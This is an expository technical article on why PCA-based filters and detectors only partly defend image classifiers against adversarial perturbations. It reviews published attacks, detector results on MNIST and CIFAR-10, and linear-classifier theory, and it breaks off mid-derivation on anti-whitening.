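# Why adversarial perturbations confined to the leading principal components defeat PCA filters

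## Adversarial examples, principal components and the PCA filter

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. A PCA filter uses it to defend a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Images vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along many others, so the filter can keep the first group and delete the second while losing very little of the input. If the attacker's alterations lie mostly in the deleted directions, the filter removes most of them too. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) tested this defence on handwritten digits and smartphone motion data in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. More recently, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared ordinary PCA with a variant of it as the first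 stage of an image classifier in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*.

### Adversarial examples and their size

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label while leaving every pixel within its legal range:

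$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^d .$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every network and image tested, a change that a person could hardly see made the network misclassify the image. Random noise does much less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits nearly unreadable, but about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and the theory behind the PCA filter is about which directions adversarial changes take.

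Two measures of size recur throughout the literature. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel grey image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Some authors rescale the L2 norm, so readers have to convert before comparing figures across papers. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, divide it by the square root of the number of pixels, so their 0.06 is about 1.7 in plain L2. Neither norm tracks human perception exactly, as Carlini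 and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, measured in L2 unless stated otherwise. This distance is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 2 proves that the distance is at most 2, and a better attack may lower that bound. Some researchers run targeted attacks, which must reach one particular wrong label, while others accept any wrong label. The smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one.

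### Two attacks and two attackers

The fast gradient sign attack is the cheap one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss (the quantity that training makes small), $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the true label. For a small change the loss rises by roughly the inner product of the gradient and $\delta$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, that product is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. One gradient computation is enough. With $\epsilon=0.25$ the attack made a simple one-layer classifier misread 99.9% of test digits. Bhagoji and colleagues also use a version that drops the sign and scales the gradient itself to a chosen L2 length.

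Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack is slow and looks for the smallest perturbation it can find. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw scores for each class, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ (often 0) sets how clearly $t$ must win. The second term falls as the score for $t$ overtakes the others. The constant $c$ balances the two terms: if it is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the perturbation grows longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search on $c$, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

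Whether a defence appears to work can depend on which of the two attacks is used. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. The fast gradient sign attack is not designed to find the nearest adversarial example, so its failure is weak evidence that the nearest one is far away.

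The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much, and NIST (2025), the American standards institute, includes it as a heading in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An unaware attacker builds the perturbation against the unfiltered model, then submits it to the filtered system. An informed attacker knows the filter and its parameters and attacks the whole system. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also describes an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it but not the trained parameters. Stopping an unaware attacker is a low standard for a defence, because the protection may last only until someone finds out about the filter. Bhagoji and colleagues accept this and present their filter as a defence against informed attackers as well.

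What the unaware attacker knows also differs between experiments. Bhagoji and colleagues retrain their classifier on filtered data, so an attacker who has copied the original model is wrong about both the classifier's weights and the filter. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) put their filters in front of a public network without changing its weights, so their unaware attacker has the right network and is wrong only about the filter.

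### Principal components

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so an image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify than MNIST.

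PCA begins with $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each written as a column of $d$ numbers. The first step is centring, which means computing the mean image $m$ and subtracting it from every image. The second step is to form the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top ,$$

a $d\times d$ table whose entries record how strongly each pair of pixels rises and falls together. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the images along $v$ is $v^\top C v$. The direction that makes this largest is an eigenvector of $C$, which means that $Cv=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The variance along it is then $v^\top C v=\lambda v^\top v=\lambda$, so each eigenvalue is simply a variance. Among the directions at right angles to the first, the one with most variance is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and the process continues until there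 are $d$ principal components $v_1,\dots,v_d$ with $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d\ge 0$. Bhagoji and colleagues leave out the factor $1/N$, which multiplies every eigenvalue by $N$ and changes neither the components nor their order.

The components form a complete set of axes. Any image is the mean plus a weighted sum of components,

$$x=m+\sum_{j=1}^d c_j v_j,\qquad c_j=v_j^\top(x-m),$$

and the weights $c_j$ are its coefficients. The first $k$ components account for a share $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)$ of the total variance. On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found that 331 of the 784 components hold 99% of it. Nothing in the calculation uses the labels. A component can have tiny variance and still help to tell a 4 from a 9, and a classifier that receives the full image is free to rely on it.

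The leading components have the largest variance and are numbered first, and the trailing components have the smallest variance and are numbered last. Many papers use other words, and some use the same word for opposite ends. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses "lower-ranked" for the trailing components. Carlini and Wagner, reporting the same finding in 2017, call them the "larger" components because their index numbers are larger. Bhagoji and colleagues use "largest" for the components with the largest eigenvalues, which are the leading ones. "High-order" usually refers to a high index number, but some writers use it for high variance. The names for the two attackers also vary, but this causes less confusion.

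| Work | Leading components | Trailing components | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | largest eigenvalue | lower-ranked, later | no fixed name | no fixed name |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | largest, top | low variance | classifier mismatch | white box |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | first, earlier | larger, later, last | zero-knowledge | perfect-knowledge |
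| Shaham and colleagues | leading, first, largest | filtered | gray-box | white-box |

### The filter and its two forms

Let $V$ be the $d\times k$ matrix whose columns are the $k$ leading components, and let $P=VV^\top$. The PCA filter is

$$F(x)=m+P(x-m)=m+\sum_{j=1}^k c_j v_j .$$

The filter keeps the first $k$ coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The $k$ leading components span the retained subspace, and $P$ projects onto it. The columns of $V$ are orthonormal, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix and $P^2=P$, which means that filtering an image twice gives the same result as filtering it once. The filter's average squared error on the training images equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, $\lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_d$, which is the smallest error possible for any projection onto $k$ dimensions. If the data are centred, as Bhagoji and colleagues assume, the mean $m$ is zero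 and the filter is just $Px$.

Suppose an image has two pixels that usually have similar brightness, with a mean of $(0.5,0.5)$. The leading component is then $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, along which both pixels brighten together, and the trailing component is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, along which one brightens as the other darkens. With $k=1$, every entry of $P$ is one half. The image $(0.7,0.5)$ differs from the mean by $(0.2,0)$, which the projection turns into $(0.1,0.1)$. The filter therefore returns $(0.6,0.6)$, which has the same average brightness as the original image but no contrast between the pixels.

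In practice the filter takes two forms. In the first, the classifier receives only the $k$ coefficients, $z=V^\top(x-m)$. Bhagoji and colleagues fed them to fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and Steunou and colleagues also fed them to a small network. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images, cannot use this input because it applies the same small set of weights to each patch of neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring PCA coefficients do not correspond to neighbouring pixels.

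The second form, the reconstruction filter, avoids this by computing the full-size image $F(x)$ and passing it on. Carlini and Wagner tested it in 2017 with a convolutional network they trained on the filtered digits. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a network whose input layer applies the projection during both training and use. The input size stays the same, and an attacker who has the model also has the filter.

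Both forms contain the same information, since $F(x)=m+Vz$ and $z=V^\top(F(x)-m)$. For a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries), Bhagoji and colleagues point out that training on either form gives the same classifier. With neural networks, the form determines which architectures can be used after the filter, so comparisons between filtered and unfiltered networks have to account for any difference in architecture.

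The defender's main decision is the size of $k$. A smaller $k$ leaves the attacker fewer directions but also gives the classifier less information. On MNIST, a small $k$ still allows high accuracy. Carlini and Wagner trained fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 coefficients, and every network with more than 25 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of at least 97%. A PCA detector uses the same components but doesn't remove any. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector computes the trailing coefficients (on MNIST, those from the 700th onward), divides each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and flags the image as suspect if the variance of the results is abnormal.

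In the two-pixel example, the filter removes all of the perturbation $(0.1,-0.1)$ but none of $(0.1,0.1)$, which is the same size in both norms. Whether deleting the trailing components limits an attacker who knows about the filter, or only one who does not, depends on how far a typical image is from the decision boundary when the attacker can move only within the retained subspace. That distance must be compared with the distance when the attacker can move in any direction, and with the distance for an undefended network.

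## Do adversarial perturbations sit in the trailing components?

A PCA filter can only stop a perturbation that lies mainly in the components it deletes. The best-known evidence that perturbations lie there comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose PCA detector separates clean images from adversarial ones using only their trailing coefficients. But a perturbation can be easy to detect in the trailing components even when much of it lies elsewhere. On one of their three datasets, the difference the detector picks up also comes from a quirk of the images.

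### How the detector works

The detector's first step, dividing each coefficient by the square root of its eigenvalue, goes by the name of whitening:

$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}} .$$

After whitening, every coefficient has a variance of 1 across the training set, so a value of 5 is equally unusual in the 3rd component and the 3,000th. The detector uses only one feature, the variance of the trailing entries $w_q,\dots,w_d$ of a single image.

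Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs with 12,288 numbers each. They attacked each classifier with a single fast gradient sign step of 10/255 per pixel and, separately, with repeated steps of 1/255 and a penalty on the L2 norm. They kept an adversarial image only if the classifier gave more than 50% probability to a randomly chosen wrong class. Their scores, in percent, were as follows.

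| Dataset | First coefficient used | Fast gradient sign: AUROC / AUPR | Iterative attack: AUROC / AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th of 12,288 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 92.4 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th of 3,072 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 92.8 / 91.2 |
| MNIST | 700th of 784 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a random clean one. AUPR summarises the fraction of flagged images that are adversarial as the detector flags more images. Guessing gives 50% on both.

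Whitening makes these high scores easier to achieve than they look. In the two-pixel example, suppose that natural images have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the leading component and 0.01 along the trailing one. An attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.1, which adds 0.07 to both coefficients. After whitening, the leading coefficient has moved by 0.24 and the trailing one by 7. The detector would easily catch this image, but a filter that deletes the trailing component would leave half of the perturbation's squared length. The detector works if even a small part of the perturbation falls where natural images hardly vary, while the filter works only if nearly all of the harmful part falls there.

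### The border of the MNIST images

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment in 2017 with their own L2 attack. They trained a classifier, found the nearest adversarial example they could for each test image, and measured how heavily a set of $N$ images uses each component:

$$S(j)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |c_j(x_i)| ,$$

where $c_j(x_i)$ is the $j$-th coefficient of image $x_i$. This is the average absolute coefficient, with no whitening. On MNIST they agreed with Hendrycks and Gimpel: natural and adversarial images had the same scores on the leading components and very different ones on the trailing components.

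On MNIST, adversarial perturbations show up in the trailing components because of the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 since the digits sit in the middle of the frame. These pixels have almost no variance, so PCA puts them into the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components together hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An attack that treats all pixels alike will raise some border pixels slightly above 0, and any such change falls in components in which natural digits barely vary.

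The near-zero variance of the last components probably explains why, in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, every fast gradient sign image on MNIST had a trailing variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Their detector starts at the 700th coefficient, so 74 of the 85 coefficients it uses have virtually no variance. Pixels between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25 each, so the total variance is at most 196, and the standard deviation along any of those 74 components is below about $1.4\times10^{-14}$. A perturbation coefficient of 0.04 is therefore trillions of standard deviations in size.

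The difference on MNIST is real, but it comes from how the dataset's creators framed the digits. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can avoid it by leaving the border unchanged. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, gives the same example and credits it to Stutz and colleagues, who found that most, but not necessarily all, adversarial examples leave the region occupied by natural images of the same class.

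### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, so they lack the blank border of MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. They report this result in one sentence, without figures. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of at least 92.8% on the same dataset.

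The two results can both be right, because the attacks were of very different sizes. A fast gradient sign step of 10/255 on all 3,072 numbers has an L2 norm of about 2.2. Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack was smaller, with an average L2 norm of 0.43 in another experiment in their paper that used the same settings. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.169 against their undefended CIFAR-10 network. Detection weakened as the attacks got smaller, from perfect at 2.2 to good at 0.43 to nothing visible at 0.169.

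The statistics differed too. Suppose natural images have a spread of $\sigma$ along some trailing component, and a small attack adds an uncorrelated amount with a spread of $\sigma/3$. The combined spread is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/9}$, or about $1.05\,\sigma$, and a 5% rise in $S(j)$ is easy to miss. A perturbation thirteen times larger, roughly the ratio of 2.2 to 0.169, would raise the combined spread to about $4.4\,\sigma$, which would be hard to miss.

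Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector is also more sensitive than a comparison of $S(j)$, because it squares the whitened coefficients and pools 573 of them for each image. In the small-attack case, the pooled variance rises by 11%. If the coefficients were independent and normally distributed, chance alone would move this variance by about 6% from image to image, so the detector could pick up the rise fairly often. Real photographs differ a good deal in fine texture, which would make detection harder.

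The two papers show that the detector separates two fairly large attacks from clean CIFAR-10 images, and that $S(j)$ does not separate a much smaller attack. Attributing this gap to attack size and statistic is an inference, because neither paper applied both attacks and both statistics to one network, and the classifiers also differed. Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that the detector fails on CIFAR-10 is also an inference, since they report no score for the detector itself on that dataset. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes the detector only as less effective on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which the published numbers support better.

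### Components of a hidden layer

PCA can also be applied to a network's internal activations. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They took activations from its first fully connected layer for 50,000 normal images and 4,000 adversarial ones made with an optimisation attack from Szegedy and colleagues.

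Normal and adversarial images looked alike on the first two components. On much later components, some adversarial images had coefficients 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean, which normal images almost never reach. Adversarial images also varied less than normal ones on the first 500 to 700 components and more on the last 1,000 to 1,500. A classifier built on the trailing components told the two groups apart with more than 99% accuracy.

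Li and Li nevertheless dropped that classifier. They reasoned that the trailing components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about the test could clean up those coefficients and still fool the network. This also bears on PCA filters, because if they are right, the abnormal values there are a by-product of the attack, and deleting them should not restore the right label. However, Li and Li looked at a hidden layer, and a PCA filter acts on the input, where the trailing components may matter more to the network.

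Their final detector uses the convolutional layers instead. At each layer, a linear support vector machine takes the size of the normalised PCA coefficients and the minimum, maximum and quartile values of every filter's output. The machines form a cascade in which each stage clears the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and passes the rest to the next layer. In early trials on VGG, the first stage cleared more than 80% of the normal images and no adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner quote this as an 80% true positive rate at a 0% false positive rate, counting normal images as positives, which reverses the usual convention for detectors. The full cascade reached an average accuracy of 90.7% on VGG-16 and 83.4% on AlexNet, an older and shallower network.

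Carlini and Wagner retested the scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training it on examples from their own attack. The first stage now had a true positive rate of 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing gives equal rates, so little of the original signal was left. Errors built up across the stages, and the whole cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the cascade as accepting an image only if every stage accepts it, but Li and Li use a different rule. It is therefore unclear whether the cascade's rates count adversarial images let through or natural images turned away, though the detector is useless in either case.

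The retest changed both the dataset and the attack, so we can't tell from it which of them broke the detector. In their supplementary material, Li and Li report that a detector trained on images from DeepFool, an attack that also looks for small perturbations, kept an AUROC above 90% on ImageNet. This suggests the dataset mattered at least as much as the attack, although Carlini and Wagner's attack is stronger than DeepFool.

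### Three claims that the evidence separates

People who say that adversarial perturbations "live in" the trailing components may mean one of three things: that common attacks disturb those components, that every adversarial example must disturb them, or that a classifier without them would no longer be vulnerable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that common attacks disturb the trailing components is mostly true. Hendrycks and Gimpel's scores support it for two simple attacks on three datasets, and Li and Li's hidden-layer results support it on ImageNet. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2019) reports 93.36% detection accuracy on ImageNet models, with components computed separately for each image. The effect is weak or absent for very small perturbations on CIFAR-10, and the border exaggerates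 it on MNIST.

Geometry offers a reason to expect it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They drew samples from this set by starting at random noise and changing the image until the network was confident, then measured how many directions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

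$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if it is equal in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For natural images of a single class it was about 10.

The region the network classifies as "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction, including directions in which real cats hardly vary, so the smallest change that moves a dog image into it need not stay within the few directions in which natural images mostly vary. A perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 directions would put about 19% of its squared length into the 573 components that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses. Even that share can stand out, because natural images have so little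 variance in those components. However, the samples started as noise, which already varies in every direction, so part of the spread may come from the starting points.

Measurements of spatial frequency support the same conclusion. Low frequencies are smooth changes across an image and high frequencies are fine detail. In photographs, they correspond roughly to leading and trailing components, respectively. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations against a normally trained model are spread uniformly across frequencies. Because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, a uniform spread looks like an excess at high frequencies by comparison.

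Adversarial examples do not have to disturb the trailing components. Carlini and Wagner evaded Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector with perturbations confined to the leading components. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade it themselves by adding a penalty to their iterative attack that rises without limit as an image's trailing variance approaches one standard deviation from the clean average. Under that constraint they could not produce a single adversarial MNIST digit, and the attack failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded only that typical variances "appear difficult" for these attacks to reach, and they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. These failures came from one search method, and its success on the other 8% of the CIFAR-10 images already shows that adversarial examples for that dataset need not disturb the trailing components.

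The location of perturbations also varies with the data and the model. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, and finds that the perturbations' frequency content depends too much on the dataset for any general rule to hold. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the perturbations were already concentrated at low to middle frequencies under normal training. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the model's preference for certain frequencies also matters, and that the damaging part of a Tiny-ImageNet perturbation is mainly at low frequencies. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel detected attacks on Tiny-ImageNet from the trailing coefficients with an AUROC of at least 92.4%. If low frequencies correspond to leading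 components, their detector was picking up a side effect of the attack, and the part that fooled the classifier was outside the trailing components.

In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) still assume that adversarial noise "mainly resides in least significant principal components", and argue that a person would notice noise in the leading ones. But a smooth change in brightness can be hard to see if it is faint, and the definition of an adversarial example does not require leading-component perturbations to be large. Their detector does not depend much on this assumption. It adds random noise to an image's trailing coefficients and raises an alarm if the classifier's answer changes, on the theory that adversarial images lie close to the decision boundary.

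A PCA filter works only if removing the trailing components removes all or nearly all of the vulnerability. Common attacks do disturb those components, but that doesn't show that removing them is enough. A perturbation may have a conspicuous part in the trailing components and an effective part in the leading ones, and an attacker who loses the trailing directions can search again in those that remain. *A Fourier Perspective* reports a similar result for frequencies. Perturbations of the normally trained model are concentrated more heavily at high frequencies, but deleting those frequencies from the input does not make the model robust, because it is vulnerable at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest.

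*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested published defences for ImageNet classifiers against attacks limited to low frequencies. The defended models were about as vulnerable as undefended ones, which suggests that their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies. The paper did not find the same weakness in the best CIFAR-10 defence of the time, and attributes this to the images being so small that their range of frequencies is too narrow for the limit to matter. Frequency bands only approximate principal components, so these results cast doubt on whether a PCA filter removes the vulnerability, but they don't measure how much protection it gives.

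## Why discarding trailing components protects against an unaware attacker

Bhagoji and colleagues measured the filter's protection on classifiers they had retrained for filtered inputs. The defender replaces each clean training image with its $k$ leading coefficients and trains a new classifier of the same kind on these coefficients, with the original labels. The system then converts every incoming input in the same way. The components come from the training images alone, so an attacker cannot change them at test time.

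The filter also takes little compute. With $k=80$ on MNIST, converting each image takes $80\times784=62{,}720$ multiplications. In a fully connected network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, the filter reduces that layer's multiplications from 78,400 to 8,000, so the defended network needs slightly fewer multiplications in total than the original.

A defender could put the filter in front of the old classifier without retraining it, as Shaham and colleagues did with their filter. The classifier would then lose whatever its weights on the trailing components contributed. Retraining would compensate by finding the best weights for the remaining coefficients.

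### Large weights on small variances

The argument for the defence is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with two classes. Let $a$ be its weight vector and $a_j=v_j^\top a$ the part of $a$ along the $j$-th component. The classifier's score for an image is

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^d a_j c_j ,$$

and the sign of $s(x)$ decides the class. From one image to the next, the term $a_jc_j$ varies with a standard deviation of $|a_j|\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. For a component of variance $\lambda$ to influence the score as much as the others do, its weight must therefore be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A component with a ten-thousandth of the variance of another needs a weight a hundred times as large.

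Large weights make the classifier easier to attack. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $a^\top\delta$, which is at most $\|a\|_2\|\delta\|_2$ in size and reaches that limit only when $\delta$ is a multiple of $a$. The cheapest attack in the L2 norm therefore moves the image straight along the weight vector, and the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|a\|_2}.$$

The trailing weights increase $\|a\|_2$ and so bring the boundary closer. They also determine the direction of the attack, because the perturbation's coefficients are proportional to the $a_j$. In the example above, the low-variance component gets ten thousand times as much of the perturbation's squared length as the other component. With ten classes, as on MNIST, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the weight vectors of the true class and a rival class.

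Now suppose that an unaware attacker computes $\delta=-\epsilon\,a/\|a\|_2$ against the old classifier, and the defender's new classifier has weights $u_1,\dots,u_k$ on the retained coefficients. The new score changes by

$$-\frac{\epsilon}{\|a\|_2}\sum_{j=1}^k u_j a_j .$$

The filter removes all the terms with $j>k$. If most of the length of $a$ was in the trailing components, most of the attacker's perturbation has no effect.

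Bhagoji and colleagues checked the premise by plotting the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained on MNIST against the variance of each component. As the argument predicts, the weights tend to be larger where the variance is smaller, though the first component is an exception. This doesn't seriously weaken the argument, because the $1/\sqrt\lambda$ rule gives the weight a component needs to count as much as the others, while its trained weight also depends on how well it separates the digits.

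### The role of regularisation

Whether a linear classifier puts large weights on trailing components depends heavily on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained linear SVMs to tell MNIST 3s from 7s at seven strengths of this penalty. They compared each SVM with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Under the strongest penalty, the SVM's weight vector was about 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid classifier's. Under weak penalties, the angle grew to about 83 degrees, the trailing components began to dominate the SVM's weight vector, and very small perturbations could change its answer.

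The SVM with the lowest test error lay between these extremes. Its weights were roughly proportional to the standard deviation along each group of components, the reverse of the $1/\sqrt\lambda$ rule, so the trailing components had small weights. The low-variance components dominated only when Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty further, which also raised the test error. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes the same change in SVMs trained on each pair of digits, with 3,000 images per class. As the penalty falls, the boundary fits the training data better by tilting towards directions of low variance.

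Tilting barely affects the classifier's accuracy on natural images, so training on their labels does little to prevent it. Tanay and Griffin work out a case in which the data follow a normal distribution with a millionth as much variance along one direction as along another. Turning the weight vector towards the low-variance direction, from 9 degrees to 81 degrees, changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it multiplies the distance from a typical image to the boundary by about $\cos 81^\circ/\cos 9^\circ$, or roughly a sixth.

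It is unclear how far this undercuts the plot by Bhagoji and colleagues, because the two measurements differ in more than the strength of the penalty. Tanay and Griffin used two digits instead of ten, and they removed the part of each weight vector along the difference between the class averages before examining the rest. Still, their results suggest that large trailing weights result partly from overfitting, so a defender with a linear classifier might get some of the filter's benefit by regularising more.

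### Why a network does not learn the filter for itself

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so it could learn to do the projection itself. Bhagoji and colleagues consider this possibility, since it would make a separate filter pointless. But ordinary training does little to make the layer learn the projection. Natural images have very little in the trailing components, so the network's outputs and loss on the training set are nearly the same whether the first layer ignores those components or multiplies them by random numbers.

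The arithmetic of gradient descent makes this more precise. For one unit in the first layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's weight vector is a sum of training images, each multiplied by a number that depends on the image:

$$\nabla_a J=\sum_n g_n x_n .$$

If all the training images lie in a subspace, every training step changes the weights only within that subspace. The part of the weight vector at right angles to the subspace keeps its random initial values.

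Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what these leftover weights do. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained only that layer's weights, and assumed that the data lie exactly in a subspace that misses $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions. If a fraction $q$ of the hidden units is active at an input in the subspace, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ the part of the output's gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

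$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2d}} .$$

For data confined to 32 of MNIST's 784 dimensions, with half of the units active, this comes to about 0.49. A small step out of the subspace can therefore change the output by about 0.5 per unit of length, even though the training images do not vary in that direction.

A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under stronger conditions, moving along a single direction outside the subspace can flip the network's answer for any input in it, though the required distance varies with the input. The proof requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. On MNIST, where $d=784$, no network with more than three hidden units can meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover realistic networks there. They call this a limitation of their proof technique.

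Their experiments fill part of the gap. They projected MNIST onto 32 principal components, trained a three-layer network on the result, and attacked 200 randomly chosen points with projected gradient descent. When they started the first layer from smaller random weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to directions outside the data subspace needed larger perturbations, while attacks confined to the subspace were almost unaffected. In their theory, L2 regularisation, which adds the squared length of the weights to the loss, has a similar effect because each training step multiplies the leftover weights by a constant slightly below 1.

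The same effect should apply more weakly to real photographs, which do not lie exactly in a subspace. If the images are centred, the update along $v_j$ is a sum of terms $g_n c_j(x_n)$, and $c_j$ is typically about $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ in size, which is small for trailing components. Training therefore changes the trailing weights slowly, and much of their random starting value may remain.

Unlike a network, an SVM has no weight along directions in which the training images never vary, because its weight vector is a combination of those images. Tanay and Griffin found none at any strength of the penalty. A network can have trailing weights that it learned from small but useful variations and others left over from the start of training. A PCA filter makes both harmless by setting the inputs they multiply to zero.

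### Anti-whitening

Bhagoji and colleagues also propose a softer transformation, which they call anti-whitening. It is the reverse of the whitening step in Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, because it exaggerates the differences in variance between components instead of removing them. It can be written as

$$c'_j=\lambda_j^{\gamma/2}\,c_j ,\qquad \gamma>0 ,$$

so the trailing coefficients shrink relative to the leading ones but do not vanish. Setting $\gamma=0$ leaves the data alone, and $\gamma=-1$ gives whitening. A larger $\gamma$ suppresses the trailing components more strongly. The PCA filter, by contrast, multiplies each coefficient by either 1 or 0.

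The effect on a regularised linear classifier follows from a change of variables. If the classifier puts weight $u_j$ on the transformed coefficient, its weight on the original coefficient is $a_j=\lambda_j^{\gamma/2}u_j$. The penalty on $u_j^2$ is then a penalty on

$$\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j^{\gamma}} .$$

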